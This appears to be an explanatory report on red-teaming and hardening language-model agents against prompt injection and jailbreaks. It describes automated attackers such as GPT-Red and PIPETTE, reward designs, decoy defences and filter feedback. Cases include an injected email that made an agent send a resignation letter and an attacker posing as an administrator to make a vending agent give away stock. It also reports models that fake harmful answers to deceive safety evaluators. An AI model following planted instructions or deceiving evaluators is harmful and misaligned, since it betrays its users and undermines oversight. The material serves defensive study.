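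Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of agents share notes and their best attempts. Its goal in each case was to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Each attempt scored 0 for calling the wrong tool and 0.4 for calling the right one, with up to 0.6 more for correct details. On the Paris hotel task, this would give partial credit for a booking with the wrong dates. The attacker could reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The Gemini tests measured the model alone, without the protections Google puts around it. All the targets were much less resistant when the attacker used a more capable model, so a defence that passes such a test now may fail it a year later, when attackers have better models.

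## Hardening models with the attacks that red teams find

A developer can train a model on the attacks that succeed against it. Researchers call this adversarial training, and they first used it on image classifiers, which they trained on altered pictures paired with the correct labels. With language models, a red team attacks the model and keeps the attempts that succeed, and the developer trains the model to resist them. The developer then tests whether the model still does its ordinary work, because a model that refuses every request would also resist the attacks. The red team then attacks the new model and the cycle repeats, since the training may have stopped only the attacks it included.

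### Ignoring an instruction and finishing the task

A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request. An injection is harder to handle, because the user has asked for something legitimate and the agent needs the material in which the attacker has hidden the instruction. In the hotel example, the page that tells the agent to book in Paris may also list the London prices. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use a simple reward for training an agent in this situation:

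$$r=u\,(1-a)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if it did what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. An agent that books only the London hotel gets 1, and one that books only the Paris hotel, both hotels or neither gets 0.

This reward is the same for an agent that gives up and one that obeys the attacker, although the two need different corrections. In another method, the developer records the agent's steps on a clean page, then trains it to imitate them when the page contains an injection. The agent gets no feedback once it strays from the recorded steps.

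Training by reward and training by imitation can both make an agent less useful. He and colleagues trained two small open models on attacks that PISmith and RL-Hammer had found, and counted how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each model could finish with no attack present. Llama-3.1-8B finished 39 before training. It finished 25 or 29 after training by reward, depending on which attacks it was trained on, and only 15 or 16 after training by imitation. Qwen3-4B started at 60 and fell to 53 or 59 with rewards and to 48 or 52 with imitation.

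### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that developers can avoid such losses. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its performance on other tasks. They continuously ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and used what they learned from Gemini 2.0 to improve Gemini 2.5.

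The attacker they had in mind wants an agent to send a user's private information to an outsider, for instance by planting an email in an inbox that the user will ask Gemini to summarise. The attacker doesn't know the private information in advance, so the planted text has to work in many different inboxes. To develop one, the attacker can invent $N$ conversations with made-up secrets and measure the share in which the text $x$ fails:

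$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-s_i(x)\big)$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the agent gives away the secret in conversation $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A text that works in three of ten invented inboxes has a loss of 0.7, and one that works in four has a loss of 0.6. Averaging over many cases therefore turns a yes-or-no outcome into a score that can rank attempts. It doesn't help with texts that never work, which all have a loss of 1.

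Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. They also warn against calling a model secure when it is merely too weak to carry out the attacker's instruction. They consider adversarial training insufficient by itself because nobody can list every possible attack, so they also recommend defences in the application and the infrastructure around the model.

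### OpenAI's first automated red teams

OpenAI's work on automated attackers began with the problem of generating varied attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted that an attacker trained by reward tends to find one successful attack and repeat it almost unchanged. A language model that only follows written instructions produces more varied attacks, but few of them succeed.

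First, a language model writes a long list of goals, such as getting another model to urge its reader to exercise every day, and a yes-or-no question to check each one. An attacker then trains on these goals. For injections, its reward is the probability that a judge model answers "yes" to the question, so two failed attacks can earn different rewards.

The attacker still settled on a fairly small set of tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it write several attacks in a row while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded it for succeeding in a style or with tactics it had not yet used. They reported that the resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier methods and still highly effective. They recommended training the target on these attacks as a further step, but did not do so themselves.

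By December 2025, OpenAI was running the whole hardening loop on the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that can test a draft injection on a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced, which is far more than a pass or fail, and the attacker uses them to revise its draft and try again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, and it considers access to it an advantage over real attackers.

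In one attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI didn't report attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

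### Training the attacker and the defenders together

OpenAI announced a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, on 15 July (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), explains how it works. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models learn at the same time. It used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models.

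Each round starts from one of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place in it where an outsider could plausibly plant text. GPT-Red may change a single tool result or a few unimportant files. It tests drafts on the defender, up to a limit, and submits a final version. The defender then encounters that version while it works on its task. For the hotel example, a simplified version of the rewards would be:

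| What the agent does | GPT-Red's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Books the Paris hotel | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the planted text and books the London hotel | 0 | 1 |
| Stops without booking anything | 0 | 0 |

GPT-Red also gets no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to a fully harmful answer, so failed jailbreaks can still earn different rewards. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

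The attackers also learned to exploit badly written checks. In one task, the rules forbade emojis and other symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic checker counted the reply as a violation. A defender trained on that false violation might learn to avoid Chinese, which would make it less useful without making it safer.

While drafting an attack, GPT-Red can see the defender's run, and often token probabilities and comments from judge models. Wallace and colleagues measured the value of such feedback using an untrained attacker. With the same number of queries, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the difference grew as the number of queries rose.

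Self-play also affected how varied the attacks were. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, it had to look for the weaknesses of the one it faced. After a run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against new ones, and they were more likely to repeat themselves. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker also ended up more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

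### How well GPT-Red attacks

In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-Red scored 84% and people scored 13% when attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Part of this lead may come from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target.

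The meaning of the 13% is also unclear. OpenAI calls both figures shares of scenarios in its announcement, but Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. If 13% is the average success rate of individual human attacks, people may together have broken many more than 13% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of kinds of attack that it never produces.

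OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system, a vending machine business in its office. The agent that runs the business, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy where it could rehearse attacks and see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. In the message that worked, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator.

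This is a single case, but it shows that an attack tested in a simulation can work on a real product. OpenAI says the simulation closely mirrored the real deployment, and an outsider would find it hard to build one as accurate.

In a third test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. Training helped most in the harder scenarios, where an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. In the easy ones, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red.

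### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, or since GPT-5.2, according to the paper. The table gives the failure rates OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6. A direct injection is text in a chat message meant to override higher-authority instructions, such as the developer's.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
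|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the Dziemian contest, replayed | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of that contest | under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | about 4%, down from about 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

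The 0.05% figure is the most favourable apart from the result for the replayed human attacks, which are a fixed list. It measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples, so it gives little idea of how the model would handle a different attacker. The last row is a better test of that, but it may overstate the everyday risk because OpenAI deliberately kept the strongest attacks for testing, and because grading errors can prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

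OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than the company's best commercial model had four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how many attacks still work, because the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. According to OpenAI, the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

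Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-Red, but there is some independent evidence about GPT-5.6-Sol, the model it helped to train. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill*, which had trained on other models, broke 7.3% of cases on Sol within ten attempts. This supports the claim that Sol resists most injections, but it also shows that the 0.05% rate is a poor guide to results on other tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 0.05% counts single attempts at direct injection, while the 7.3% counts cases in which at least one of ten planted texts worked on an agent.

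### When more attacks teach less

He et al. tested whether a red team with more successes produces a better defence. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same models on 560 AgentDyn cases and kept every attack that worked at any point. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

They then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that were not used in training: a fixed attack, TAP and a search that evolves its best texts. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column is for PIPETTE, the attacker that He and colleagues built.

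| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The first gap is eight cases, and the other three are one or two cases each. If the two sets of results were independent, two equally good defences would differ by at least eight cases about one time in twelve by chance. The 40 cases were known weak spots, so the counts don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

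Lost usefulness also makes the first row harder to interpret. The copy of Qwen3-4B trained on PISmith's attacks finished 59 ordinary tasks, while the one trained on RL-Hammer's finished 53. The RL-Hammer copy may resist attacks partly because it is less able to complete any task, including an attacker's. This can't explain the Llama result, where the copy trained by reward on PISmith's attacks was slightly worse at both resisting attacks and finishing ordinary tasks.

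The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection is worse, but it shows that doubling the number of broken cases need not give a better defence. Large collections are not always harmful, since PIPETTE's was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row.

He and colleagues think that the difference is partly due to how many techniques a collection contains. If 970 of 1,000 attacks use one technique and the other 30 use three more, a random batch of 64 training examples will contain about 62 of the common technique and two of the rare ones combined. Once the model resists the common technique every time, it learns nothing from further examples because they bring equal rewards, just as an attacker learns nothing when all its attempts fail. Meanwhile, the model gets little practice with the rare techniques.

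### Rewording as a substitute for variety

PISmith and RL-Hammer both discourage repetitive attacks, but they do so by measuring differences in text. PISmith rewards its attacker for keeping its word choice unpredictable. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few words with other attacks, and attacks whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were far from those of other attacks.

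RL-Hammer's attacker was rewarded for producing varied attacks. Its developers found that it earned this reward by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while the technique stayed the same. The variety score was only a proxy for differences in technique, and these surface changes were the easiest way to raise it.

Embeddings can fail to show that two attacks are similar, although in principle they should capture meaning better than a count of shared words. An injection is full of details such as email addresses and account numbers, and these can affect its embedding more than the part that redirects the agent. Two attacks that depend on the same false claim that the user's task is already finished can then look very different because they concern different accounts.

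### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE tries to measure the technique itself. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An algorithm then reduces thousands of descriptions to a short dictionary of basic techniques, chosen so that a combination of a few entries can approximate each description:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

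where $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding of a description, $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_K$ are the dictionary's entries, and most of the weights $\gamma_k$ are zero. Combinations are useful because one attack can use several techniques at once.

When the attacker produces a new attack, a judge model rates how completely the closest entries explain it. Rescaling that rating gives a score $E$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns an extra reward of

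$$c=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost fully, with $E=0.9$, earns 0.1. One that it hardly explains, with $E=0.2$, earns 0.8. Failures earn nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

This reward lets the attacker learn even when every attempt succeeds. If four attacks on the hotel agent all work, the ordinary reward is 1 for each, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. If three of them repeat a known technique and the fourth is new, the extra reward is still higher for the fourth. The extra reward can't help when every attempt fails, because $c$ is then zero for all of them.

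PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new technique and repeat it for the full reward. Each rebuild keeps the old entries, because otherwise the attacker could return to techniques it used earlier.

He and colleagues used the same score to check whether the collections kept gaining new techniques. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes up to successive points in training and measured how well these explained a separate set of published attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising early and sometimes fell, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, respectively.

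These scores come from language models that nobody has checked against human judgement, and an attacker might learn to get an old technique scored as new. PIPETTE's collection was also larger and more varied than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of weak defences.

A customer can apply the same distinction to a vendor's claims. The number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing the red team did. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

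### Correcting individual steps

The second half of PIPETTE addresses the problem that the reward scores an agent that gives up the same as one that obeys the attacker. It first trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It then gives the agent feedback on every token it writes after reading an injection, using information available only during training.

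The developer knows which text is the injection, so the same model can score each token of the agent's output twice, once after a note telling it to ignore the injection and once after a note telling it to obey. The token's reward depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{p(\text{token}\mid\text{ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token}\mid\text{obey the injection})}$$

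Suppose the hotel agent is filling in the city for its booking. If "London" has a probability of 0.6 after the first note and 0.1 after the second, its reward is 1.79. If "Paris" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, its reward is −2.30. The agent learns which word was the mistake, whereas from the reward for the whole task it would have learned only that something went wrong. He and colleagues limit the size of this reward and add it to the reward for the overall result.

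They tested the parts on Qwen3-4B, using 420 cases with a fixed attack and the 97 tasks without one.

| Training | Cases hijacked, of 420 | Ordinary tasks finished, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 60 |
| Reward for the result only | 15 | 58 |
| With the two checks added | 10 | 59 |
| With token rewards as well | 6 | 63 |

Most of the protection came from the ordinary reward. The additions mainly kept the agent useful, though the differences in the last column are only a few tasks. The method also worked on larger open models. Training reduced the number of test cases that the evolving search broke, out of 40, from 28 to 2 on Qwen3.6-27B and from 37 to 4 on GPT-OSS-20B. Under that attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished 36 of the 40 user tasks after training, compared with 39 before.

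### Attacking the hardened model again

He and colleagues ran the loop once. They attacked the hardened models with searches, but did not train a new attacker against them and then retrain the models. They acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. They also suspect that a second pass might not get started. A good defence could create a cold-start problem for the next red team, in which an attacker copied from the original model succeeds too rarely to learn.

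Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI are more optimistic. They expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better signal, which will make later models more robust. Self-play gives some reason to believe this, because the attacker and defenders improve in small steps and the attacker rarely faces a target far beyond its ability. In their experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to stop a technique and rose again when the attacker found another. But these results cover one training process at one company, and GPT-Red did not train against the finished GPT-5.6.

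New kinds of attack are still turning up. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI had seen this spread only in simulation, and said it would train future models to resist such injections.

A developer without OpenAI's computing budget could use a sequence of easier targets, as *Climbing the Hill* does, and train the next attacker first on earlier versions of its own model. These are likely to share some of the newest version's defences.

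## Limiting the information a deployed system returns

A provider can also make attacks harder without retraining the model by returning less information with each reply. In the image attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, attacks that received less information needed many more queries but succeeded almost as often. Withholding information therefore helps most when the provider also limits the number of queries, for instance by banning accounts. It also makes the service less useful to the customers for whom most of these outputs are provided.

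| Output | What it tells an attacker | What the attacker can still use without it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a chosen opening | Replies, comparisons in text, stand-in models | A measure of the model's confidence |
| Filter scores | How far an input was from passing | The verdict | The ability to set their own threshold |
| Training loss for each example | How likely the model finds a chosen reply | Losses averaged over many examples | A way to find faulty training examples |
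| Reason for a refusal | Which part of the request caused it | The refusal itself | Help with rewording a harmless request |
| Partial reply | How much text appeared before the filter acted | The final verdict | Text that appears as the model writes it |
| Agent's action log | How far the agent went towards the attacker's goal | Visible effects, such as an email | A record of what the agent did for them |

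### Probabilities and scores

Providers already differ in whether they return token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues tested their comparison attack, OpenAI's interface returned them for some models, and Anthropic's did not return them for any.

Rounding the values instead of removing them would hurt honest users more than attackers. The losses in Hayase and colleagues' search usually differed enough for an attacker to tell the best and worst candidates apart even after rounding to the nearest whole number. But a developer who uses log-probabilities to decide whether to trust an answer needs to distinguish probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.65, which would both round to a log-probability of 0. Returning exact values for only the few most likely tokens is a better compromise, because an attacker mostly needs the values of unlikely ones.

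A service can hide its filter's score and return only the verdict, but this protects the filter only if the attacker can't obtain a copy. Anyone can download Llama Guard, for example, and compute its score for any input without querying the service that uses it.

Training losses present a similar choice, which Google settled in 2025 by restricting its fine-tuning service at some cost to honest developers.

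### Reasons and action logs

Explaining a refusal can show an attacker what to change. PAIR's attacking model, for example, learns mainly from the target's replies. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Of these, 12 succeeded on the first attempt, 36 within three attempts, 80 within four and all 100 within five.

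The later attempts must have been better, because if every attempt had the same chance of success, the number of attacks succeeding for the first time would have fallen with each step. The refusals may not have caused all of this improvement, because the attacking model could also build on its own earlier prompts. A fixed notice would remove the explanation but still show that the attempt had failed. It would also force a user whose harmless request was refused to guess which word caused the problem.

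The case for withholding action logs is weaker than for any other information a system returns. An attacker who plants text on a web page never sees the logs of other people's agents, so hiding logs from owners hinders only attackers who rehearse on their own accounts. Owners may need the log to discover an attack, because a hijacked agent can still finish the task its owner gave it. A provider can show every action while withholding the model's reasoning and any filter scores, which help an attacker more than they help the owner.

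### Holding back a partial reply

Many chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it. If a filter interrupts the reply, the text already displayed gives the attacker a graded signal. Suppose the filter cuts off the mystery chatbot after ten words in one attempt and after 80 in another, when it has begun to describe the final scene. Both attempts failed, but the second came closer, and the attacker also keeps the 80 words.

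*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the user none of the model's reply until a separate check of the request has finished. The model starts writing as soon as the request arrives, and the system stores the reply while the check runs. If the check blocks the request, the user sees only a refusal.

Running the check while the model writes its reply limits the delay. If the reply takes eight seconds to write and the check takes three, the user waits about eight seconds for the full reply, instead of 11 if the model started only after the check. Without a check, the first words could appear almost immediately. If the filter reads only the request, the service could start displaying text after three seconds. A filter that has to read the whole reply can't finish before the model does, so users can't see the reply as it is being written.

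DoubtProbe's check reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-72B from 29.3% to 10.0% on one benchmark. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of requests in one harmless set and 1.6% in another. These figures give little indication of how much an attacker would have learned from partial replies.

### Refusing to compare

Withholding numbers can't remove a signal that the model gives in ordinary text. The comparison attack of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, needed no probabilities. A provider can switch off a log-probability field, but customers pay partly for the model's ability to identify which of two texts better fits a description.

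A provider could train its models to refuse such comparisons, as GPT-4o mini already did in the jailbreak tests. Zhang and colleagues found that most other models often refused to rate a jailbreak prompt numerically but usually treated comparing two prompts as harmless.

Such training would have to distinguish an attacker from people who ask the same question for good reasons. A safety researcher may want to know which of two prompts is more likely to produce a harmful reply, and a moderator may ask which of two messages looks more like a scam. Many judge models are general-purpose language models used to make this kind of comparison.

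If attacks are rare, most of the requests a model refuses would come from honest users, even if it is good at identifying attacks. Suppose a provider receives a million requests for comparisons a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. If the model refuses 90% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the others, it turns away 900 attack requests and 9,990 legitimate ones.

Some comparisons also look harmless, such as the question in the image attacks of which of two photographs was less likely to contain a certain object. An attacker whose target refuses can also ask a different model, as AutoInject does, but refusal still removes the more direct signal, which is the target's information about itself. A provider could reduce the downside of refusal by letting vetted researchers use a version of the model that answers these comparison questions.

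### Random decisions

Adding noise to a signal also weakens it. Suppose a filter gives each input a score from 0 to 1 and normally blocks everything above 0.5. In the simplest scheme, the filter reverses one verdict in ten at random.

If a filter flips 10% of its verdicts at random, an attacker can recover the true verdict by sending the same input several times and taking the majority. The result is right 90% of the time after one query, 97% after three and 99% after five, so the attacker needs about three to five times as many queries for each reading. The flips also affect everyone else's requests. If the service receives a million harmless requests a day that the filter would have allowed, it blocks 100,000 of them, and it lets through a tenth of the harmful requests it would have caught.

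The provider could limit the randomness to borderline inputs. For example, an input's chance of being blocked could rise evenly from 0% at a score of 0.4 to 100% at 0.6.

| Filter's score | With a fixed threshold | With a random decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Never blocked | Blocked 20% of the time |
| 0.56 | Always blocked | Blocked 80% of the time |
| 0.58 | Always blocked | Blocked 90% of the time |

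A harmless request that scores 0.44 now fails one time in five, and the user who repeats it sees the filter contradict itself. The attacker may actually be better off. Under the fixed threshold, the inputs at 0.56 and 0.58 were identical failures. Now the attacker can find out which is closer to passing by sending each many times. The attacker may not even need to, because five tries with the input at 0.56 get it through at least once with probability

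$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

Random decisions can thus create the intermediate signal that they were supposed to hide.

One remedy is to compute the random choice from the input and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. Repeating a query then reveals nothing new. But the attacker can send slightly reworded versions and average the verdicts, much as Ilyas and colleagues averaged over noisy copies of a picture. Two honest users who ask the same thing in different words may also still get different verdicts by chance.

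### Replies that imitate success

A provider can also give the attacker false information. When the system detects an attack, it returns harmless text designed to look like a successful jailbreak. If the attacker's judge model classifies this decoy as a success, the search stops before it finds a real jailbreak.

Zhao and colleagues built a defence of this kind called ProAct. One model checks whether the target has refused a request. If it has, a second model writes a decoy. A third judges whether the decoy looks harmful and relevant enough, and sends it back for revision if it doesn't. The second model receives only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something genuinely harmful. Some of its decoys are strings of meaningless symbols presented as encoded instructions.

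The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests. X-Teaming is an attack that develops over a whole conversation.

| Attack | Target | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 3% |
| TAP | GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 0% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 9% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-5 mini | 54% | 29% |
| X-Teaming | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 52% |

ProAct almost eliminated successes by the simpler searches, but X-Teaming often still succeeded many times. On another benchmark, X-Teaming still succeeded on 74% to 80% of requests against three open models. By itself, ProAct acts only after the target refuses, so it can't interrupt a conversation without a refusal. A separate filter can also trigger it. On GPT-4.1 mini, an output filter alone limited X-Teaming's success rate to between 8% and 26% on four benchmarks, and adding ProAct reduced it to between 0% and 2%.

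Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, tested a similar idea with a simpler kind of decoy. It consists of a cooperative opening, a harmless passage built from the request's own words and a follow-up question. They ran three automated attacks on 50 requests each, with Llama Guard as the filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 checked the claimed successes that were not decoys, and a person settled their disagreements. These are the results on Vicuna-13B:

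| Attack | Claimed successes, filter blocks | Real successes, filter blocks | Claimed successes, filter returns decoys | Real successes, filter returns decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Decoys made GPTFuzz stop after an average of 6.8 attempts instead of 37.5, and it nearly always reported success. AutoDAN-Turbo usually ran until it exhausted its budget. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the decoys distorted the scores the attack used to choose its next strategy.

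*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prolong the conversation instead of ending the search. It gives vague answers that seem to make progress, and becomes more evasive as the attack develops. The tests used 100 prepared attack conversations of three to ten turns. On GPT-4, 5.7% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 11.8% for the best of four other defences. Judge models rated the attacker as misled in 59% of cases, compared with at most 28% for the other defences. The targets were older models, and prepared conversations can't show how an attacker would change course after spotting the deception. Longer conversations use the provider's computing power as well as the attacker's.

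### When the attacker checks the result

All these defences depend on the attacker believing the judge. Soosahabi and Namsani calculate what happens when the attacker also checks some of the replies that the judge passes. Let $\beta$ be the share of harmful replies that the filter misses, $t$ the share of real successes that the attacker's judge passes, and $\gamma$ the share of decoys that it passes. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would have worked without the filter. The share of passed replies that are real is then

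$$\eta=\frac{\beta\,t}{\beta\,t+(1-\beta)\,\gamma}$$

However many queries the attacker sends, checking $K$ passed replies finds a real success with a probability of at most

$$1-(1-\eta)^K$$

Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful replies. A lenient vote among six judges passed 97% of real successes and 71% of decoys in their tests, which makes $\eta$ about 6.7%. The limit is then 7% with one check, 29% with five, 50% with ten and 97% with 50. Without decoys, a single check would be enough under the same assumptions. The decoys therefore raise the average number of checks per success to about 15, but they don't make success impossible.

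A stricter judge reduces this effect. The strictest vote tested passed only 8% of decoys, though it also rejected 18% of real successes. With that vote, the limit rises to 35% with one check and 88% with five.

They also gave PAIR a judge that knew about the decoys and required each apparent success to work in two out of three repeats. The judge still accepted 35 decoys, but PAIR found two real successes out of 50 requests, compared with five when the filter simply blocked. That difference could easily be due to chance. PAIR still stopped at the first reply its judge accepted, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who tries the result, finds it useless and resumes the search.

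Knowledge of the deception made a much larger difference in a test of decoy computers, which defenders place on a network to attract intruders. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an automated hacking agent recognised 97% of the decoys when it had a list of clues to look for, and 19% when it did not. The decoys were publicly available and had known features, so text written afresh for each request may be harder to recognise.

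How hard it is to check whether an attack succeeded depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker can decode a string of symbols in seconds and can check the Paris booking or the novel's ending just as easily. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their analysis because an attacker who can easily check every attempt doesn't need a judge. Decoys should work best when checking requires expertise or a laboratory, and worst against injections whose effects the attacker can see.

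### Who else the decoys mislead

A filter that returns decoys makes the same mistakes as one that blocks, but the people it wrongly flags receive misleading text instead of a refusal. If it flagged 2% of harmless requests, about the rate of DoubtProbe's check, a service with a million harmless requests a day would give 20,000 misleading answers a day. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on ordinary users, and they accept that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct did not change two models' scores on the IFEval benchmark, which tests instructions on things like length and format. A model has little reason to refuse such instructions, so the benchmark doesn't measure the harm to people whose requests the model wrongly refuses.

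When a filter mistakes a legitimate question for an attack, the harm depends on the decoy it returns. A string of symbols wastes the user's time, but a plausible answer with a deliberate error could be dangerous. A nurse who asked for the maximum safe dose of a sedative would look elsewhere after a refusal, but might not after receiving a wrong dose. The model that writes the decoys can also produce genuinely harmful replies, as happened when Soosahabi and Namsani simply told a model without safety training to write misleading ones.

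Decoys also interfere with testing. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models fake harmful answers without any separate defence. The researchers gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and pretending to comply. Many often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes when instructed to, and fakes deceived every judge tested, including StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier.

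A developer can identify these replies in ways an outsider can't. A separate decoy system can record which replies it wrote. For fakes written by the model itself, the researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), and the classifiers reliably separated deliberate falsehoods from honest answers. Outside testers see only the text, so they could report many jailbreaks that never happened. A provider that uses decoys would have to switch them off for such tests or tell the testers afterwards which replies were false.

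## Detecting a search across many queries

Returning less information forces an attacker to send more queries, but this protects a service only if the provider notices them. A filter that judges each query alone can miss a search in which no single query looks unusual. Batch-level monitoring examines many queries together to detect the search itself.

Automated searches have features that ordinary use mostly lacks. The queries resemble one another because the attacker makes each one by changing an earlier one, and many are refused because most attempts fail. They also arrive faster, or at more regular intervals, than a person would send them.

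Suppose the mystery chatbot refuses 1% of the questions it receives, and one account gets 20 refusals in 200 questions. If refusals were independent, the chance of at least that many would be less than one in a trillion. But refusals come in clusters, because when the chatbot refuses a fan's harmless question, the fan will reword it and try again. The count is a good reason to look at the account, but it doesn't prove an attack.

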